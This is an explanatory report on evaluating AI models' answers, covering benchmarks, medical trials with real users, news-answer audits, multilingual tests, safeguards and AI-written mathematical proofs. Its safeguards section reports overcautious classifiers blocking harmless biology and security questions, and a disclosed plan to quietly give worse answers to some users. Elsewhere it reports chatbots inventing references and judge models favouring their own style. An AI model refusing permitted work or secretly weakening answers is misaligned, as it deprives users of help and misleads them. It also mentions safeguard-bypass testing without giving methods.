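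### Short answers and open research tasks

Low marks on long answers could reflect harder questions or stricter marking. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI benchmark, allows a partial comparison because it has both short and long questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

Former medallists and national coaches from international science olympiads wrote the short questions. In one, a drug changes the length of a gene's RNA, and the model has to name the process that mainly drives the change. The whole answer is "RNA polymerase elongation rate". Researchers wrote the long questions, each of which would take a researcher at least three to five hours. In one, the model has to explain how altering certain nitrogen atoms in a nickel-based pigment affects its structure, spectra and reactions. A rubric divides ten points among the parts of the explanation.

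GPT-5.2, the best model in the study, answered 77.1% of the olympiad questions and 25% of the research questions correctly. With less reasoning effort, it scored 67.5% and 18%.

Some of this gap comes from the pass mark. A research answer counts as correct only if it earns at least 7 of the 10 points, so a model's score would rise from 0% to 100% if it earned 7 points on every question instead of 6. The researchers also discarded or rewrote questions on which OpenAI's internal models did well. The 25% score suggests that GPT-5.2 could seldom complete most of the steps in a piece of scientific reasoning, even though it was very good at problems with a single short answer. It doesn't mean that three quarters of each answer was wrong.

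Research questions can also be hard for models when no rubric is needed to mark them. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 330 multiple-choice problems based on materials research for aircraft, computer chips, robots and fusion reactors, including some unpublished work. In a typical problem, the model reads how an experiment was set up and selects the correct findings. Selecting all the correct options and no others earns one point, selecting only some of them earns half a point, and selecting any wrong option earns zero. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

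On problems with several correct options, 83% of the models' wrong answers included something plausible that the study had not found. Five general-purpose models all failed to give the exact answer to 129 problems. On 81 of these, at least three models chose the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would have picked it.

In a problem about carbon fibre embedded in a plastic, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 all explained why a stronger bond between the fibre and the plastic does not necessarily make the material stronger, but only Sol chose the answer that matched the measured result. All three would have scored well under a rubric that gave points for the explanation, but the multiple-choice format gave credit only for the prediction.

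Materials scientists run experiments because they can't reliably predict the results, so a human expert might also score well below 100%. Chen and colleagues compare the models only with one another, not with human experts. They found that specialist training raised a small, freely downloadable model from 36.7% to 55.4%, about level with Astra. Part of the general models' shortfall is therefore probably due to limited knowledge of the field, or too little practice with this type of question, rather than weak general reasoning.

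### Every point, on every attempt

In some professions, a nearly complete answer may be of little use. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, built its Legal Agent Benchmark on this view. *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes tasks modelled on work at a large firm. An AI agent (a model that can open files and use software) receives an instruction and a client's documents and has to produce work for a lawyer to review.

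The agent passes only if its work meets every criterion. One task, about a change of control at a company, has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents. Harvey argues, in a passage quoted by Clawdbytes' *Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark* (2026), that a report that finds eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful", because a missed risk could change the terms of the deal.

When Artificial Analysis first ran the test, Claude Fable 5 led with a pass rate of 14.2%. This is compatible with work that is almost entirely right. An agent that met each of 57 criteria 97% of the time, with its misses falling at random, would pass only

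$$0.97^{57} \approx 18\%$$

of the time. It is also compatible with dreadful work on most tasks and perfect work on a few. A law firm would want to know which, since a lawyer can quickly add one missing clause but may have to redo a bad report. The all-or-nothing rule also treats the 57 criteria as equally indispensable, which is hard to believe. Partners review junior lawyers' drafts because those drafts miss things as well, and the pass rate would be easier to interpret beside a junior lawyer's.

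An answer can also contain every point on the marking list and still include an invented one. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* therefore checks the work against the client's documents. Work with a material hallucination now gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations strongly affected which work lawyers preferred. The new scores cannot be compared with the old 14.2% or with those from Vals AI, which runs its own version of the test.

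Business analysts often have to produce a single number, so testers can check their work without a rubric. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, on subjects from health spending to river and weather data. The main difficulty is usually deciding which source to use, which exceptions apply and how to calculate the figure, rather than doing the arithmetic. Agents can run code and fetch web pages, and they get credit for a question only if they answer it correctly on all five attempts.

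GPT-6.2 Astra answered 50 of the 80 questions (62.5%) correctly on every attempt, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark*, passing Claude Opus 5, which led with 54% in August 2026. Astra is not among the top three for average accuracy on a single attempt, where third place stands at 70.5%. It must therefore have been right on no more than about one in five attempts at the other 30 questions, so asking it again would seldom fix a wrong answer.

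Other models are much less consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 81% of the questions at least once but only 41% on all five attempts. Artificial Analysis examined 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models and found that in 57% of them the model had chosen a wrong source or interpretation early and kept using it. This kind of error is hard for a client to notice because the calculation that follows can be flawless.

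### Tests in which models outscored doctors

Models have beaten professionals in some comparisons, most clearly in medicine. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 realistic health conversations and about 48,000 criteria for marking the replies. GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than doctors who wrote their own replies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Doctors could still improve the answers of earlier models, from September 2024.

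GPT-4.1 marked both its own replies and the doctors'. OpenAI checked its marking and found that it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. This suggests that its marks are reliable on average, but it could still slightly favour replies written in its own style.

Length may matter more, because each conversation has roughly ten criteria and a doctor who writes three accurate sentences can easily lose to a model that writes a page and covers more of them. OpenAI's newer test, HealthBench Professional, covers clinicians' own work and adjusts scores for length. GPT-5.4, in a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians, still outscored the physicians, with its largest leads in documentation and research tasks. The highest score in LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* is 60.5, for GPT-5.6 Sol.

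OpenAI deliberately included difficult cases, so the score of 60.5 doesn't estimate the quality of the model's everyday replies. The test also leaves out much of a doctor's job, including work inside a hospital's record system. Within those limits, the comparison is evidence that experts don't always write better answers than models. The result may differ from EuroExec's partly because the doctors were marked against rubrics written by other doctors, while the experts in EuroExec had the advantage of being marked against their own.

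### How far to trust the marks

Experts often disagree about long answers. Arnal and colleagues measured this with Kendall's *τ*, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If two markers place *C* pairs of answers in the same order and *D* pairs in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

For the markers' order of preference, *τ* was 0.34, which means that two experts agreed on about 67% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. They agreed on about 71% when the ranking came from checklist scores. The mark for any single answer is therefore rough, but most of the noise averages out over hundreds of questions, and about 150 would have been enough to establish the order of the six models. Averaging can't correct a bias that the markers share, or a checklist with many points that nobody asked for.

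Judge models are cheaper and more consistent than human experts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Arnal and colleagues tried as a judge, agreed with individual experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. This doesn't make it the better judge, because a consistent marker will usually agree with two inconsistent ones more than they agree with each other. It ranked the six models in the same order as the humans did, but it exaggerated the differences in general quality, scoring Fable 5 at 4.54 instead of 4.14 and Mistral Large at 2.72 instead of 3.04. On the checklists, it gave every model a lower score than the humans did. GPT-5.5, for example, got 51% of the points instead of 58%, and a shift of that size matters a great deal when the pass mark is 60%.

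Research from 2024 found that models can recognise their own writing and tend to favour it. GPT-5 marked all the answers in FrontierScience, including its own. On the research questions, it tied for first place with the newer GPT-5.2 and beat GPT-5.1. Wang and colleagues call its lead over GPT-5.1 surprising, and a preference for its own style could partly explain it. Removing questions that OpenAI's models answered well lowers those models' scores, and nobody can tell from the totals which effect is larger.

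Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge in XpertBench and ranked itself last of 14 models, so any favouritism was too weak to help it much. To keep the judge close to human standards, Liu and colleagues showed it, for each task, a GPT-5 answer that experts had already marked. The judge's preferences then agreed with the experts' 52 percentage points more often than they disagreed, which would mean 76% agreement if there were no ties. Models also wrote the first drafts of the rubrics. Experts revised these drafts but may have overlooked points that the models had missed.

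Under a rubric, a good idea earns no credit if the rubric's author didn't think of it, and a writer can gain marks by mentioning everything in the hope of hitting the listed points. The second problem was small in EuroExec, where longer answers scored only very slightly better. GPT-5.5 wrote by far the longest answers and received relatively poor marks for communication.

The missing human scores are harder to make up for. Wang and colleagues say their research questions are so specialised that a fair baseline would need experts from the same narrow field. Those experts would also need several hours for each question, while a model may finish in minutes, and testers would have to decide whether to let them search the web or ring a colleague, as they would at work. Experts allowed to do both would be the right comparison for the ideal, but an expensive one. Human marking also makes it hard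 to add newer models. Arnal and colleagues warn that extending EuroExec becomes impractical once the original experts have left, because a new group would mark differently and the whole study would have to start again.

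## Answers as ordinary users receive them

The experts who write test questions usually include the facts a good answer needs. An ordinary user has to decide what to mention without knowing what matters, then read the reply, judge it and act on it. Someone with meningitis may type that their head really hurts but leave out the stiff neck.

Users may also get a cheaper model than the top-ranked one. According to thezvi, Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most tasks and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects. He thinks Fable won't be appreciably better for most household purposes, so users of the cheaper default may lose little on everyday questions. A careless web search, a question in a language with little training text, or a safeguard can also keep a user from getting the best available answer.

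### The Oxford trial of medical self-assessment

The best-known test of models with real people is a randomised trial led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Bean, Payne and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, so they tested an earlier generation of models.

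Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. For each one, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used OpenAI's GPT-4o (340 people), Meta's Llama 3 (343) or Cohere's Command R+ (314), which searches the web before it answers. The 301 people in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. In each of up to two scenarios, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses from every group. They also gave the full scenarios to the models.

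| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one when talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

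People who used a model were worse at naming a relevant condition than people who didn't. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which means it succeeded at most about 48% of the time. The four groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and were right 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for random choice. Perfect communication between people and models would still have left many wrong choices, because the models alone chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases on average.

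The model's knowledge of the condition failed to reach the user at two points, the first of which was when users described the problem. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes, such as focusing on a minor detail like "Saudi Arabia", or recommending an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

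The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Users went on to name one in at most about half of those conversations. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions users gave in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. Choosing well from such a list takes medical knowledge, which users were hoping to get from the model.

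Two people with the same scenario, a dangerous bleed around the brain, received opposite advice from a language model. One described the "worst headache ever" and was told to go to hospital, while the other described a "terrible" headache and was told to lie down in a dark room, according to Newsmax's *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026). The change of wording may have caused the difference, but one pair of conversations can't rule out random variation, which occurs even when the wording stays the same.

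Cheaper tests did not predict these failures. The models sometimes scored above 80% on multiple-choice medical licensing questions about the same topics as scenarios in which fewer than 20% of users succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and struggled with different scenarios. Tests such as HealthBench, which grade a model's reply to a prepared conversation, leave out the same human steps.

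The participants were paid £2.25 to act as patients. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, Ethan Goh, who leads a group evaluating medical AI at Stanford University, points out that people may consult a chatbot differently about their own health. A real patient can report a symptom that no script mentions and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be too frightened to do so. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) similarly argues that when models are tested on their own, the format of the test accounts for some of their apparent mistakes about how urgently a patient needs care.

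OpenAI responded that it had retired the model used in the trial and, citing internal data, that its newer models were significantly better at health questions. The newer models' replies are very likely better. Bean and colleagues also expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether the people using them will do any better.

### Letting the assistant ask the questions

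Doctors ask about symptoms rather than relying on patients to know which ones matter. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether a model could do the same. They recruited 13,917 people with real symptoms through the company's Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of an assistant. The basic version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The second asked a fixed list of standard medical questions, and the third could skip irrelevant ones. The last two chose their own questions, and one of these also updated its list of possible diagnoses after each reply.

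Breda and colleagues checked the results against diagnoses that participants said a clinician had given them. They counted the assistant as correct if its five suggestions included that diagnosis. The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the basic one, and how they chose their questions mattered less. The two versions that used standard questions had a combined accuracy of 77.5%, and the two that chose their own had 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

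In 517 cases, other clinicians read the same conversations and made their own lists of five possible diagnoses. When only one of the two lists contained the diagnosis, that list was the assistant's about 72% of the time. The clinicians couldn't examine the patients or ask them questions, so this doesn't show that the assistant was better than a doctor's appointment.

Only about 9% of the participants reported a diagnosis. Some already knew it when the conversation began, which may have influenced how they described their symptoms. Breda and colleagues also scored the assistant's list, not the patient's decision. Their results suggest a remedy for the first loss in the Oxford trial, but don't show whether patients would pick the right item from a list of five or know how urgently to seek help.

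Although the study ran into 2026, the basic version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a lighter and older model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results are encouraging because good questions evidently raised the accuracy of a model that was never among the strongest.

A Chinese trial studied the Oxford question on a larger scale. Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025, according to the registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Participants used either DeepSeek or a search engine. According to Veeva, the design also compares their answers with their unaided first guesses, DeepSeek's answers and doctors' decisions. The first guesses can show whether a model leaves people's opinions unchanged or leads some of them to abandon a correct one. The Oxford trial could not distinguish between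 these outcomes. None of these trials shows how people would fare with Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### How people judge a reply

Some users reject correct answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examines how people decide whether to accept a chatbot's answer. When the chatbot was right, people who knew the topic or generally trusted chatbots were more likely to agree with it. Those who thought the question was hard for a chatbot tended to disagree, and so got it wrong. More trust would have helped them, but would presumably hurt whenever the chatbot was mistaken. A confident tone doesn't show whether an answer is correct, yet two participants in the Oxford trial appear to have relied on the model's manner. One of them remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

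Reading a correct answer may also teach people less than finding it themselves. *Althea* (2026) describes an experiment in which 961 people judged whether claims were true. Some had help from one of two chatbots, some searched for themselves, and a control group did neither. In a later session, those who had searched for themselves judged 77.1% of claims correctly, compared with about 58% for the chatbot groups and 49.3% for the control group.

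The advantage of searching is probably smaller than it looks. Only 45.8% of the people in the search group came back for the later session, compared with at least 67% in each of the other groups, so those who returned may have been unusually keen.

### Searching the web, step by step

An assistant goes through five steps in a web search, and each one can introduce an error. Suppose someone asks in April when the first Sunday ferry leaves for a small island.

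The model first writes a search query. If the query omits the year, or if another island has the same name, the answer may be based on the wrong pages. A query can also repeat a false assumption in the user's question. The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice* gives the example "Which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer?", which assumes that such clinics exist. A search for those words may well return the clinics' own advertising.

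The model then chooses among the results. For the ferry, it might pick a travel blog with last year's timetable over the operator's notice. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) measures this step for medical questions by comparing the studies in 720 chatbot responses with those in reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. In an average response, the Cochrane reviewers had used 61.9% of the studies and had considered and rejected 11.4%. The other 26.7% aren't necessarily bad, since they could include research published after the review.

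The chatbots differed in how many studies they listed and in what share of them were in the Cochrane reviews. Gemini listed only 3.9 studies on average, of which 69% were in the reviews. ChatGPT listed 15.8 with a slightly lower share, 64.6%, so it gave roughly ten studies from the reviews compared with Gemini's three. Claude listed 12.3 and had the lowest share, 52.3%. A patient who wants one trustworthy source might prefer Gemini's short list, but a researcher who relied on it would miss most of the evidence.

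Next the model reads the pages. It may overlook a footnote saying that Sunday sailings start in May, or take a joke literally. Journalists who checked answers about the news in 2025 found opinion and satire presented as fact, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals.

A model that combines several pages can introduce an error that none of them contains. If it takes the start of the season from one ferry timetable and the departure time from another, it may report a sailing that has never run. On medical questions, it may give an unsupported claim the same weight as a large body of research.

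Finally, the model attaches citations. It may link to the operator's home page, which has no information about Sundays, or attribute the blog's mistake to the operator. The answer might still be correct, but the reader can't confirm it from the link. A wrong answer with a respectable link is worse, because few people will check it.

Small error rates add up over the five steps. If each step goes right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole process goes right only

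$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%$$

of the time. Real systems can do better than this by searching again when the results look wrong, and many slips at one step do no harm at the next.

A chatbot that writes references from memory, without searching, can easily make up a plausible author, journal and year. In February 2025, researchers put 50 health questions to the free versions of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) and also asked them for lists of ten scientific references. The median list was 40% complete, and none of the 25 lists was fully accurate. Some references had the wrong authors or broken links, and others cited papers that did not exist.

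Experts judged 49.6% of the answers in the same study problematic. The Telegraph India's *Do you use AI for medical advice, health research?* explains that this means a reader who followed them without professional guidance could plausibly come to harm or choose an ineffective treatment. The rate is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. Experts rated 32% of the answers to open-ended questions highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed-ended ones, and people mostly ask open-ended questions about their health.

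### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

News is a severe test of retrieval because the right answer may have changed since the morning. The largest audit comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025, according to a companion guide by the EBU and BBC.

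The EBU and BBC report that 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. Some of these answers were also among the 20% with major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, according to The Sofia Globe's *Study: AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time*.

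The headline figure of 45% therefore covers more than false answers. About four in five answers had no major accuracy problem. An answer with every fact right could still count against an assistant if it credited the wrong broadcaster. That error matters a good deal to the broadcaster and to a reader who wants to check the answer, but less to someone who only wants to know who won an election.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, and problems with sources in 72%. The other three assistants each had problems with sources in less than 25% of their answers. If all four gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17% for sources and 35% for significant problems of any kind. So a fault in one product accounts for much of the overall rate. Because the broadcasters tested finished products, the fault may have been more in how Google's assistant displayed its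 sources than in the underlying model.

The journalists who marked the answers had an interest in the result. They were judging how technology companies use broadcasters' work, and the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing rules. This could have made the journalists strict about attribution, but they were also unusually well placed to notice when an assistant misreported a story.

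An earlier BBC study had found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about its own news, and ASIS International puts the comparable figure in the new audit at 37%. The assistants were improving quickly, so the 2025 rates shouldn't be used as estimates for late 2026. Such figures stay useful only if the research is continually updated, and the EBU said it was seeking ways to continue it on a rolling basis.

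### Accuracy in other languages

The broadcasters found problems in all 14 languages and concluded that language was not the cause. But all 14 have a public broadcaster and a steady supply of online news. Many other languages have much less text for a model to learn from or search.

Testers usually measure this by translating an exam. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model scored 85.5% on MMLU in English and 62.0% in Telugu, an Indian language with tens of millions of speakers but far less online text than English. After correcting for blind guessing among four options, as before, the scores are 81% and 49%. OpenAI used machine translation, so some of the difference may come from translation errors.

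Average scores have risen a great deal since then. According to thezvi, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 96% on GMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, and the best earlier Claude model scored 94%. But an average across languages can hide a serious weakness in one of them. A model that scored 97% in 39 languages and 57% in a fortieth would still average 96%, even though it would be a poor source for speakers of the fortieth language.

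Translated exams also tend to reflect the concerns of the country where they were written. A Telugu speaker is more likely to ask about land records in Hyderabad than about American constitutional law. Tests based on local exams come closer to the questions such users ask. Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GMMLU, 92.9% on MILU, which covers Indian languages, and 90.5% on INCLUDE, which collects regional exam questions, according to a reader's summary in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* on Hacker News. The slightly lower score on INCLUDE may reflect weaker local knowledge or harder questions.

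All of these are multiple-choice tests in tidy prose. They don't measure how well a model answers when a worried parent mixes two languages in one message, or when a search in the user's language returns only three relevant pages. The Oxford team plans to repeat its medical trial in other countries and languages, which would be a much better guide to what these users receive.

### Answers that the system withholds

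A user may also get a worse answer because the company considers the best one too risky to give. One way to tell whether a model is deliberately restricted or unable to answer is to ask the same model without the safeguard, as Anthropic's paired Fable and Mythos models allow. If Mythos can design a protein but Fable passes the request to another model, the safeguard is the obstacle.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it added separate AI systems, called classifiers, to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers. A request that triggered a classifier went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

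Artificial Analysis measured a higher rate, about 8% of the tasks in its intelligence index and 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, The Decoder reports. This and the 5% rate can both be right, partly because the index has a much larger share of science questions than ordinary conversations do. The 5% rate also counts sessions, which can contain many requests, and a session counts if even one request triggers a safeguard. If every session had ten requests and triggers fell at random, a 5% rate for sessions would mean that only about 0.5% of requests triggered a safeguard. For an ordinary user, the difference between the two measurements is therefore larger than 5% and 8% suggest.

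The loss from rerouting a question depends on how much better the first model would have answered it. Fable scored a little over seven points higher than Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam. If its advantage would have been the same on the 9% of exam questions that were rerouted, rerouting lowered its overall score by less than one point. Someone who works in virology may lose much more, since most of their questions may go to the weaker model and Fable's advantage may be greatest on those questions.

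Anthropic defends the limits by arguing that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities they could not get elsewhere, for example in developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why dangerous requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Someone planning an attack can also describe the work as ordinary research. The company therefore blocks clearly dangerous requests and, as a safety margin, some that are very probably harmless.

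Even an accurate classifier will mostly stop innocent people, because so few users are malicious. Suppose that one in 100,000 biology questions comes from someone planning harm, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will stop about 1,000 harmless questions for every dangerous one. If *p* is the chance that a flagged question is dangerous, *H* the harm from answering a dangerous one and *C* the cost of withholding an answer from an innocent user, the limit is worthwhile when

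$$pH > (1-p)\,C.$$

In this example *H* must be about 1,000 times *C*. That is easy to accept if the harm, *H*, is an epidemic and the loss, *C*, is a somewhat weaker answer from Opus. It is much harder to accept when the model refuses outright to explain a blood test, since answering would barely help an attacker.

The calculation also assumes that the safeguard works and that the attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic reports that outside testers, who were offered rewards, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal way around its safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such methods completely. A safeguard that only slows a determined attacker is still useful, though less so than one that stops them.

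Excessive caution caused clear problems when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. A colleague of The Decoder's reporter found that the filters also caught harmless questions about medical physics and basic security reviews. Customers still had to pay for rerouted requests. People who repeatedly get weaker answers to innocent questions may start avoiding the subject or switch to a less careful product.

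In August, Anthropic reported that a revised classifier had reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now mostly reach Fable, while those about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still go to another model, which by August was Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeats the 85% figure in its report on Fable 5.1, probably for the same improvement, and adds that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions. The 55% reduction Anthropic claims for Fable 5.2 is in addition to these.

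These are the company's own figures, and they show only relative change. A 55% reduction could mean that blocked requests fell from 100 in 10,000 to 45, or from 1,000 to 450. Users would learn more from the share of harmless questions that still trigger a safeguard in each field.

A model can also refuse because of its own training, without any classifier. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refuse harmless requests in the areas it tested, which include its usage rules and users' wellbeing. The EBU and BBC guide lists refusals of legitimate news questions among the faults of assistants in 2025. In the health study of that year, the chatbots refused only two of 250 questions, and experts thought many of their answers were bad. A flat refusal would not have been the best response to most of the badly answered questions either. A person asking which alternative clinic can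 cure their cancer needs to hear that the premise is false and where to find proper treatment.

Withholding damages trust most when the user can't see it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic disclosed in its documentation for Fable 5 that the system would quietly give worse answers to people trying to build competing frontier models, though the company has since retreated from this. A user who can see that a question was rerouted knows to ask elsewhere, but someone who isn't told that an answer was deliberately weakened will reasonably take it for the best the model can do.

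## Questions whose answers are not yet known

A panel of experts can't write an answer key for questions nobody has answered yet, but it can often describe what a good reply would look like.

| Kind of question | Example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open problem | Is every even number above 2 the sum of two primes? | A proof or disproof that others can check, or else an account of what is known so far |
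| Future event | Will it rain in Lisbon on 1 March? | A well-calibrated probability |
| Unrecorded fact | What did a stranger have for breakfast in 1962? | "Nobody knows", or a probability based on what similar people ate |
| Private fact | How much has a rival firm bid for a contract? | Who knows, and when they might publish it |
| Undecidable problem | Which computer programs eventually stop? | Correct answers where a proof exists, and abstention elsewhere |
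| Question of value | Should a town ban cars from its centre? | The relevant facts and the best reasons on each side |

It is easy to mistake an answered question for an open one. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician whose website lists them, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding solutions that other people had already published.

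### The Erdős problems

Bloom's site collects the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996). In August 2026 it listed 652 as unsolved. Some of these are central to whole fields, while others had simply attracted little attention. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a benchmark of 68 that Bloom picked for their difficulty and interest. Three of the 68 concern the number of colours needed to paint an infinite plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians knew that the answer was 5, 6 or 7, but not which.

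Testers can grade an answer to an unsolved problem if software can check the proof. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an AI agent receives each problem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument, and has to write a proof or a disproof. The agent can use algebra software and an offline library of 476,000 papers, but not the internet. Each model gets one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

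A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reported in September. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved five problems at least once. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

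Astra solved two of the five problems on every attempt, but two others on only one attempt in three. This inconsistency matters little here, because anyone can run the checker and discard the failed attempts.

The Lean requirement makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem, the proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model might therefore find a proof but run out of money before it can write the code. This is becoming less of an obstacle. In September Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in just under two weeks, according to 72news.ru (2026), and thezvi reports that a thousand agents running Fable 5.2 later did it in 30 hours.

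By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them solved by OpenAI in a single release. The September scores still measure what a model could do for $300, but they soon became a poor indicator of what AI could do with more money.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

That release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a manuscript claiming that five colours aren't enough for the plane. If that is right, the number needed is 6 or 7.

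If the proof for one of these problems holds, the model has answered a question that the panel of experts could not. It is harder to estimate how often this happens. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the published full solutions cover roughly 6% of them. But OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved others.

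Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to list the failures too, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Several mathematicians also suspect that the model generated some of the problems itself. Solving a problem that nobody had tried is weaker evidence of ability than solving one that experts had tried and failed to solve.

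About 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error in one affected two others that relied on it, and it revised 14 more. The company says it found the error in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Three withdrawals out of 722 is weak evidence that the rest are correct, because few people can have read many of the manuscripts closely. Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority without Lean proofs.

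Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet done this for the whole release.

The risk is small for one of the most important results, which concerns the Riemann zeta function. The positions of this function's zeros determine how far the prime numbers stray from their expected spacing. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of a weaker result, that none of them has a real part above 7/8, but mathematicians had never excluded a strip of any fixed width. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the library's standard definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake in it. An outsider has also repeated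 the check.

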